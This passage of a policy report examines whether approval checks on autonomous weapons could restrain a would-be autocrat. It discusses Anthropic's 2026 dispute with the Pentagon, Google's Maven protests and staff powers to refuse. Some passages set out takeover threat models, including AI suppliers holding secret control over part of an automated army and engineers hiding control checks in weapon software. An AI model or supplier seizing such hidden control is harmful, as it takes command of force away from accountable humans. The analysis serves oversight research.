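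The ruler's force would not have to match what the embargoed states were trying to build. In its 1989 paper, the CIA found that South Africa could not produce modern jets, tanks or missiles without substantial foreign help, but was already self-sufficient in the weapons it needed to maintain internal security. It made its own rifles, machine guns, ammunition and light armoured vehicles, most of them modified copies of foreign designs. A ruler acting against his own legislature needs weapons more like these than like fighter jets, so the slowest cases in the table are mostly irrelevant to him.

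But the embargoed states had a large advantage over a ruler who wants to escape an approval check, because their governments openly wanted the weapons. South Africa advertised its arms industry, except for its secret nuclear weapons. Its state arms company, Armscor, employed nearly 20,000 people, and its contractors employed an estimated 100,000 more. Most of them could see the work as a defence against foreign enemies. A ruler who removes the check has to explain why a weapon that already works needs a new version that he alone controls. The table shows how long the engineering takes when nearly everyone involved is trying to make it succeed, and leaves out any time he might lose to people who are trying to stop him.

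A state has less reason to replace a weapon when the supplier requires approval for its use than when the supplier refuses to sell it. Levine, Mouzakis and Smith (2000), in *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers*, argue that embargoes raise the effective price of imports and so make domestic production more attractive. A government that can still buy good weapons that require approval has no such reason to pay for its own industry, unless it does not trust a foreign approver in wartime. If all the approvers are the government's own officials, the main buyer for a version without the check is someone who wants to act without them, and he would have to find the money.

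## What a supplier's refusal achieved: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift two limits, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. The case shows how long a government needs to replace one supplier when that supplier's competitors are willing to sell. This is closer than an arms embargo, under which almost nobody will sell to a state, to the position of a ruler who could go to any of several firms for weapons without an approval check.

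### A limit that existed only in the contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its terms for them, and by January 2026 they could use the model for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited the two uses, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

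Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce these terms by technical means. The company could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Unlike a weapon with an approval check, Claude would still work if its users broke their promise. When the firm Vals AI tested commercial models in November, Claude often marked military targets in images in response to a plain request, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

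Claude's main military role was inside the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that organises intelligence for the Pentagon. Claude was not guiding weapons either. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts fed satellite and drone imagery from Maven into Claude and other models to identify possible targets, and used the results in one-page briefs for their superiors.

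So the case tests a supplier's power to refuse new terms, but provides little evidence about how well a lock on a weapon would hold. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon later built an autonomous weapon that Anthropic's terms would have ruled out, or that anyone involved wanted one for domestic use.

### When the designation happened

In autumn 2025 the department was planning to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to commercial AI, and asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

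Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for firms that might let an enemy sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

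News reports date the designation to February or to March because it happened in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announces online that the department will designate the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the letter |
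| 5 or 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove the products within 180 days |

The BBC counts from Hegseth's announcement, while Reuters and the courts use 3 March for the formal decision. Hegseth relied on two laws, which adds to the confusion. They are 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement statute for national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an order from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that also dates the decision under the 2018 act to 3 March. The date of the removal order remains unsettled. Lin gives 5 March, while a summary of the appeals court's later opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March. The phase-out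 should therefore have ended on 27 August by Hegseth's deadline, or on 1 or 2 September by his information officer's.

### Seven months to replace Claude

People who worked on military systems expected the change to take much longer. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, Military Times reported. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven and would have to rebuild them. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement. Others complied at once and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

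In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Google's Gemini had been on GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work, since December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the move off Anthropic's models on classified systems was about 90 per cent complete. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

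That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and 39 days after his deadline. The 220 days were about five months less than the low end of Saunders' estimate. His estimate was for replacing one system with another, whereas the Pentagon apparently kept platforms such as Maven and changed the model inside them.

Sources disagree about when Claude left Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's claim that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in the last days of September, including for operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer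 used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations, but this leaves the date of the switch unclear.

Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir changed Maven's standard model early and some users kept access to Claude. Michael and Sankar had an interest in making the change look easy, and some of the BBC's sources were former officials who may not have known the current situation. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, thought the delay showed that these tools are "not just plug and play".

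Removing Claude from everything took seven months, but the refusal probably could not have denied the Pentagon a forbidden use for that long, because a department that wanted AI for an autonomous weapon needed only one willing supplier. Lin's ruling refers to a news report that OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's models still had to pass security checks before they could run on classified networks, so the delay was somewhere between a few hours and seven months.

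The department also lost very little while it waited. Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep providing its services during the phase-out, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. The war with Iran began the day after the announcement, and the military used Claude in it. To cause the department a serious loss, Anthropic would have had to withdraw a working product in wartime. It did not try to, and it could not switch off the copies it had already delivered.

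Opinions differ on how much quality the Pentagon lost. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. By September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was defending his own policy, but AI models improve quickly, and a replacement that looked worse in March could have been better by September. A state waiting for a copy of a French fighter could not expect such quick improvement.

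### What has happened since October

The break was narrower than the word "ceased" suggests. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk in a CNBC interview on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do.

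Other parts of the government kept buying from Anthropic. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The agency is part of the department that had just called the company a risk. In May Michael said that Mythos was a separate matter because of its particular abilities. By December Anthropic was offering a newer version to vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

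That exception suggests that a supplier has much more leverage when no competitor can match its product. The Pentagon switched suppliers where several models could do the work, but where officials thought one model was special, they found a way to keep buying it from a company they had blacklisted. If only one firm could build the targeting software a ruler needed, its refusal to leave out an approval check would be much harder to get around than Anthropic's refusal was.

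### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She thought the government had probably violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, and wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Her injunction suspended the designation under the procurement statute, but she said the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other providers.

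Her final ruling on 27 August reached the same conclusion. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied a statute about sabotage by adversaries too broadly. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and written, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat.

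On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the act covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department would need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

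Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the act as covering deceptive, subversive conduct, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, observes that the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone who builds on Anthropic's models.

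On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

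Even a complete win for Anthropic would barely affect the omission argument, because neither court doubted that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere. The litigation is about whether the government can punish a company for refusing, which affects how many companies will refuse next time.

### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon believes private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the argument at more length after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over the lawful uses of something the military depends on, because commanders then can't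 be sure what will work.

Much of this is right. Voters can remove a president, but they did not choose Amodei and cannot dismiss him. A company with a veto over the army could use that veto to charge more or to help one political faction, and Forethought lists the heads of AI companies among those who might seize power. Amodei conceded the main point in his February statement, when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

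A supplier that accepts all lawful uses adds nothing to whatever protection the law already gives. The executive's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and a leader carrying out a self-coup would claim a legal basis for each step. A fixed limit on a named use does add protection, because it does not change when the government's legal opinion changes. A judge or a legislature would have a much better claim than a company to the power to set such limits, but the uses Anthropic ruled out did not need approval from either.

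The negotiations apparently touched on something like an approval check. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In his memo supporting the designation, he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and that this increased the risk. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. Either way, a senior defence official treated having to ask an outsider for consent as a reason to call that outsider a security threat. Officials might object less if the approver were a general or a judge, but they would still complain about the delay.

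Some researchers want governments to prevent any supplier from being in this position. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over what an AI system's output may be used for, which model handles which task, when models change, where the limits lie, what the system records, and who gives final approval for action. They list ways a supplier can erode that control without meaning harm, such as changing a model in an update. Another is "withdrawal leverage", the bargaining power a supplier gains because it could stop supplying.

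Wei and Shu propose making every model replaceable. The state would own the software that passes work to the models, checks their results and holds those results until an authorised person approves them. Commercial models would only provide analysis, in a common format, so that the state could swap one for another. Wei and Shu would test any purchase by asking whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. By that test, the Pentagon did badly in February and rather better by October.

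Wei and Shu acknowledge that their proposal is conceptual. They have not tested it on a real system, and it is a public version of their proprietary framework, most of which they do not disclose. Its main weakness against a ruler who wants to escape approval is that it treats the state as a single actor. The design includes an approval step before any consequential action, but the state owns that step. If one person controls the state's purchasing and software, that person can remove the step, and there is no longer a supplier whose terms would prevent this.

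### Several suppliers against one supplier's refusal

Michael, like Forethought, wants the government to buy military AI from several suppliers. He said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on one model, and an official told Vincent that the department was building an architecture to prevent "AI vendor lock". The Pentagon wants to stop a supplier from openly refusing it, whereas Forethought's concern is that a supplier could secretly control the army.

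A refusal quickly loses force as the number of interchangeable suppliers grows. Suppose each capable company has an even chance of refusing to build a weapon without an approval check, and each decides independently. With one supplier, the ruler has a 50 per cent chance of being blocked. With three, he is blocked only if all of them refuse, and the chance of that is 12.5 per cent. With four, it is about 6 per cent. Real companies do not decide independently. Henderson's warning implies that punishing one company for refusing makes the next refusal less likely, while a public commitment by one company could make it easier for others to follow.

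The protection against hidden control is also weaker than it seems. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of an automated army, one disloyal supplier would control 25 per cent of it, and Davidson thinks 10 per cent could be enough if the rest did nothing. Buying from more companies shrinks each one's share but increases the chance that at least one is disloyal.

The effect of a supplier's refusal depends on whether other suppliers can provide the same thing. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok can replace one another. Palantir is harder to replace because it operates Maven itself, and the Pentagon kept it while changing the underlying model. If Palantir had refused instead, it could probably have delayed the Pentagon much longer than Anthropic did.

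A government could buy interchangeable targeting models from several companies but require every weapon to use an approval module from an independent supplier that sells nothing else. No model maker could then secretly control the force, and a ruler who wanted weapons without approval checks would have to replace the module's supplier, because switching models would not remove the checks. But that supplier would hold the kind of veto that Hegseth called unacceptable. The arrangement also helps only if someone other than the ruler controls the requirement, since a ruler who could change it could drop the module.

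### What a joint refusal would need

If every capable supplier refused the same use, a ruler could not get around the refusal by changing suppliers. The leading American companies may be closer to a shared refusal than the dispute suggests. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's replacements, said in July that its Pentagon contracts also bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI very similar to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

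The two sets of terms may still differ in important ways, such as who decides whether a use has broken them. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer. Even so, suppliers would need to agree on what their limits mean, as well as on the wording, because a ruler would choose the company with the loosest interpretation.

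They would also have to commit before any of them received an ultimatum, because Hegseth gave Anthropic three days and its competitors stood to gain its contracts. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to sell to a customer, so the companies would probably need a legal exemption or have to make separate public promises. A law that imposed the same limit on every supplier would remove this problem, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Staff can more easily enforce promises that apply across the industry, and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

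Suppliers would be harder to punish if they refused together. A department can blacklist one supplier out of four, but blacklisting all four would leave it without their technology. It could still try to compel one of them under the Defense Production Act, or use open-weight models. If it used open-weight models, the joint refusal would matter only to the extent that the best of them were worse than the best closed models for the job in question.

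Anthropic also took a financial risk by refusing. It told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and over a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. It survived easily, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Most of its customers were outside the military. A drone maker that sells only to the army could not take the same risk, and such companies would build the weapons.

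Suppliers would finally need a way to know whether the government was keeping to the limits. Anthropic had none, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A technical limit that a supplier could enforce would be a real check, but it would also seem to fit the appeals court's definition of a supply chain risk, since the supplier could block the product's function. As American law stood at the end of November, a supplier had to either trust the government to keep to the limits or risk exclusion as a threat to national security by keeping the ability to enforce them.

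## Engineers and technical staff who can refuse to build

Autonomous weapons may replace soldiers who could refuse to fire, but a supplier that accepts a ruler's terms still needs staff to design, program, test and repair the weapons. Whether those staff can stop the ruler from fielding weapons without approval checks depends on how many other people have their skills, whether they know what they are building, and what happens to them if they refuse.

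### Skill that nobody can write down

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence that a state can depend on a small number of experts. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, skill that people have but cannot put into documents. They defined explicit knowledge as anything people can store and copy "by impersonal means" (quoted in Physics Today, *Learning to build the bomb*). If the designers retire without training anyone, their skill is lost, and a state that wanted the weapons back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

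In a newspaper summary of their evidence, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, first thought that turning plutonium into a bomb would be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task was too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviets still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it, though some of that time went on producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several British scientists had worked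 on the original.

American nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their work still needed human judgement, even with computer programs of up to a million lines. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that number was falling fast.

But MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people who take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. An American experiment also suggests that the barrier is lower for crude weapons, which may be all that a ruler needs. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified information and asked them for a credible design. They produced one, but only on paper, so the experiment did not test most of the workshop skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi consider hard to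 pass on.

A country that makes autonomous weapons with approval checks also has the skills to make them without those checks. The ruler only has to persuade or replace enough of the people who already do the work.

### Rulers who mismanage their scientists

A ruler who has experts can still fail by managing them badly. The political scientist Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 serious attempts to build nuclear weapons. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and those took about 17 years. If technical difficulty had been the main obstacle, later projects should have been faster, because much of the science had become public.

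Hymans blames politics. In the early projects, even the Soviet one, scientists largely controlled their own work and took pride in serving their country. Many later projects took place in what he calls neopatrimonial states, where one strong leader rules and institutions cannot keep him out of technical decisions. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, his 2012 book, argues that these rulers unintentionally destroy their scientists' professional commitment. China looks like an exception, but the general in charge of its bomb project, Nie Rongzhen, valued expertise above political loyalty. China tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its target and shortly before the Cultural Revolution, which disrupted its nuclear submarine project.

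Two reviewers in McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, admire the book but doubt that bad leadership explains so much. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union was a neopatrimonial state, yet had the second most efficient nuclear project in history. Gaurav Kampani notes that Saddam Hussein mostly left Iraq's nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani puts more weight on the chief scientist's authoritarian management, a shortage of trained people and weak industry. Iraq did succeed in making missiles and chemical weapons under Saddam.

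Even on the reviewers' account, a ruler can lose years without anyone refusing to work. Someone building a force for a coup would be tempted to choose staff for loyalty, and Hymans thinks that kind of management ruins difficult projects. Loyal but mediocre engineers could probably assemble small drones from commercial parts. They would struggle to write software that can tell the ruler's supporters from his opponents.

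Iraq also coerced its staff. When American bombs began to fall in 1991, the regime ordered its top nuclear workers to stay inside their plants as human shields. The order shows that a government can keep experts in a building by force, but not that force gets good work out of them, since the regime was no longer using their skills. Stalin's bomb project succeeded under a government at least as frightening, but Hymans credits the scientists' independence and nationalism. A ruler preparing a coup would struggle to inspire such commitment unless he told his engineers that the weapons were for defending the country.

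### The protest over Project Maven

The best-known refusal by technical staff was at Google in 2018, over Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI to classify objects and people in drone footage. Many Google employees learned of the company's involvement only in late February, when word spread inside the company. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reports that by May nearly 4,000 had signed an internal petition and about a dozen were resigning.

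Google then decided not to renew the contract, though it would finish the agreed work, according to Digital Trends. It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

The protest changed what Google did but did not stop Maven. Google had said it was only providing open-source software, which the military could keep using without Google's help. Other contractors continued the work, and Palantir now runs the Maven Smart System. A ruler who lost a supplier this way would need to find another, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic's refusal.

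### Google's contracts since 2025

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles. In March 2026 it added AI agents to the Gemini service that Pentagon staff already used for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). On 27 April it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

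The contract says Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also says Google may not "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say these limits do not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

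More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter against the deal before Google agreed to it. About a thousand had signed by early May, one researcher told Nolan. This time the company did not back down. Alex Turner, a research scientist who had campaigned against the deal from inside, left in June and explained why in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director left over the contracts the same month. Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

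Employees had less leverage in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists people once used to organise, and that companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers. Some staff did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it internally. Google could also point to its competitors, since the Pentagon named it as one of eight companies in the classified-network agreements announced on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

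Protest had more effect at OpenAI. After staff dissent, a senior resignation and a customer boycott, chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" Pentagon deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Because of the boycott, it is hard to say how much the staff achieved by themselves.

Neither company's staff were refusing to build a weapon. A Google researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run on a drone. Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she did not want to work for a company that would help to kill people. But she had been working on electrical grids, so her resignation did not deprive the Pentagon of anyone it needed for weapons. The protests therefore test whether staff can stop a company from selling an existing product, which is harder than withholding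 work the customer still needs. Engineers at a dedicated drone maker could withhold such work, but people who object to weapons seldom take jobs there.

### Refusing, delaying, disclosing and hiding a check

Technical staff can refuse to work on an unchecked force, work on it slowly, tell outsiders about it, or secretly build in the approval check that the ruler wanted to leave out. Refusing or working slowly makes the force take longer to build, and telling outsiders lets them detect it sooner. A hidden check could leave the ruler with a finished force that won't fire when he orders it to.

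| Power | What it needs most | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Scarce skills, or nearly everyone with those skills refusing | Willing replacements |
| Delay | Work whose proper pace managers cannot judge | Experienced supervisors or a second team |
| Disclose | Knowledge of the purpose, and an outsider able to act | Secrecy, or a ruler who has already finished |
| Hide a check | Access to the final design and little review | Inspection, testing and later updates |

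Whether refusal can stop a weapons project depends heavily on how many people have the necessary skills. Suppose a ruler needs ten engineers and four out of five refuse. If only 30 people have the skills, six are willing and he cannot staff the project, but if 3,000 have them, he has 600 volunteers. Bomb design is close to the first case and drone assembly to the second. Software that can tell friend from enemy in a city may fall in between, though the pool of people able to write it will grow if universities and companies keep training people in machine vision.

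Engineers can **delay** a project without admitting to it. Weapons projects often run late, so a manager may not be able to tell whether a delay is deliberate. But staff who stalled the removal of Claude could not stop the Pentagon from finishing it. Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced its classified deal, but one absent engineer delays a project only if nobody else can do her task. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she later said staff should have gone on strike.

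**Disclosure** needs only one person. If each person who knows a project's purpose has an independent 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent with ten people and 64 per cent with fifty. A ruler would therefore want few people to know. Disclosure can also make refusal possible, since the Google employees could not protest against Maven until somebody told them about it.

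Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs and a description of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times*, which published them in October 1986. Israeli agents had already lured him to Rome and taken him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel kept its weapons, which it had probably possessed for almost two decades, and never officially confirmed them. In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi still described an Israeli arsenal of more than 100 bombs as a rumour. Vanunu's disclosure came too late to prevent the weapons, and a ruler's opponents would need to hear about an unchecked force before it was ready. They would also need the power to act, whereas Vanunu faced a government that most Israelis supported on this question.

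**Hiding a check** in the weapon's software would be an engineer's most effective power if it worked, but also the most dangerous. The engineer would have to decide alone who could approve the weapon's use, and that person would gain secret control over part of the army. The technique is the same as in the secret loyalties Forethought warns about, though the purpose is better. Other staff would have good reason to find and remove hidden controls, because they could not tell whether a well-meaning engineer or a foreign agent had added them. The engineer would also have to preserve the check through every change to the software. There is no public record of anyone doing this to a weapon.

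All four powers work better if staff have some protection from punishment. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that DeepMind employees in Britain voted in April to unionise, and that they want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* (2026) relays the company's statement that no such vote had taken place. Google says its policies forbid retaliation against staff who raise concerns, but it fired American employees who protested in 2024 against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

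A democratic government would find it hard to punish an engineer for resigning. A ruler who expected to control the courts soon could threaten much harsher punishment, and his threats would start to work before the coup if engineers thought he was likely to win.

### Divided work, new recruits and minor settings

A ruler can weaken these powers by dividing the work so that few people understand its purpose. An engineer who improves a camera for a border drone has no reason to refuse and nothing alarming to disclose. But dividing the work slows it down. Kampani thinks Iraq's chief nuclear scientist made his programme less efficient by restricting what his teams could tell one another. Work on a drone built from standard commercial parts would slow down much less, because the people who make the motor and the people who write the targeting software have little to discuss anyway.

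Staff turnover also weakens refusal. The people who resign are those most likely to object, so each resignation leaves the remaining staff more willing on average to do the work, and the replacements join knowing what the job is. Objectors who leave can no longer delay the work or learn new information to pass to outsiders. Turner and Liguori gained a public audience by leaving, but they can no longer see what Google builds.

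Engineers may also not realize that leaving out an approval check is worth objecting to. The check may be one setting in a long list, alongside battery limits and radio channels. Teams need to test weapons without calling a minister and a judge every time, so a version that fires without approval may exist for good reasons. Commanders also have a good reason to ask for one, because jamming can block approval messages.

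If Bullock reads Google's contract correctly, a government official who finds that a safety filter blocks a lawful task can ask Google to change it, and some engineer will receive a routine request to adjust a filter. Maven was easier to protest against because everyone understood what AI for military drones meant. Engineers would be more likely to object to a missing check if a well-known rule made clear that it matters, just as accountants know that a missing signature on a payment matters.

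### A proposed veto for researchers

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (March 2026), the AI researchers Sahoo, Jain and colleagues argue that ethics statements and impact assessments have little effect because the people who write them have no authority to stop anything. They want universities, research funders and online repositories to have a formal veto over the transfer and deployment of research, while leaving inquiry and publication free. Conferences would require authors to disclose possible military uses, and professional bodies would protect members who refuse military work.

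Their example of a university committee has three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. Blocking a project takes five of the eight votes. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would review every veto each year. For a grant from a defence agency, university staff would write a memo on the risks within ten days, and the committee would then have 30 days to decide. If it missed that deadline, the grant would go ahead.

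The paper supports the idea with a simple model of why voluntary restraint fails. If *n* bodies share responsibility for a decision, and each coordinates with the others with probability α, the enforceable share of responsibility is α<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*. The paper's values of six bodies and α = 0.95 give a share of about 13 per cent.

Competition also discourages restraint. In the model, an institution that holds back by an amount *r*, from 0 to 1, when its competitors hold back by *s* on average, receives

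0.8(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*².

The 0.8 represents the military money an institution can win from more cautious competitors, the 0.3 the prestige of behaving well, and the 0.6 the cost of restraint. If every institution chooses its best response, they all settle at *r* = 0.3/(0.8 + 2 × 0.6) = 0.15, which is far from full restraint. Once a veto exists, the model sets enforceable responsibility to 100 per cent and restraint to whatever level the veto enforces. The coefficients are illustrative, and the model assumes that everyone obeys the veto, which a ruler would not do.

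Sahoo and colleagues cite nuclear inspections, the review boards that approve medical experiments on people, and export controls as precedents, but governments enforce all three. American review boards can block a study because federal regulations require their approval, and universities that skip it can lose federal money. Sahoo and colleagues see an advantage in their scheme needing no new government authority, but without that authority a state could ignore the committee or move the work to its own laboratories and arms companies. They concede that powerful states can shield themselves from nuclear enforcement, that North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and that repositories cannot stop people from copying and redistributing what they have downloaded.

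The wording of the veto also doesn't cover the ruler's weapon. One of its triggers is the use of research in autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control". A ruler could truthfully say that his drones attack only on a human's order, because he gives the order himself. A committee could object to a missing check only if the trigger mentioned approval by more than one person.

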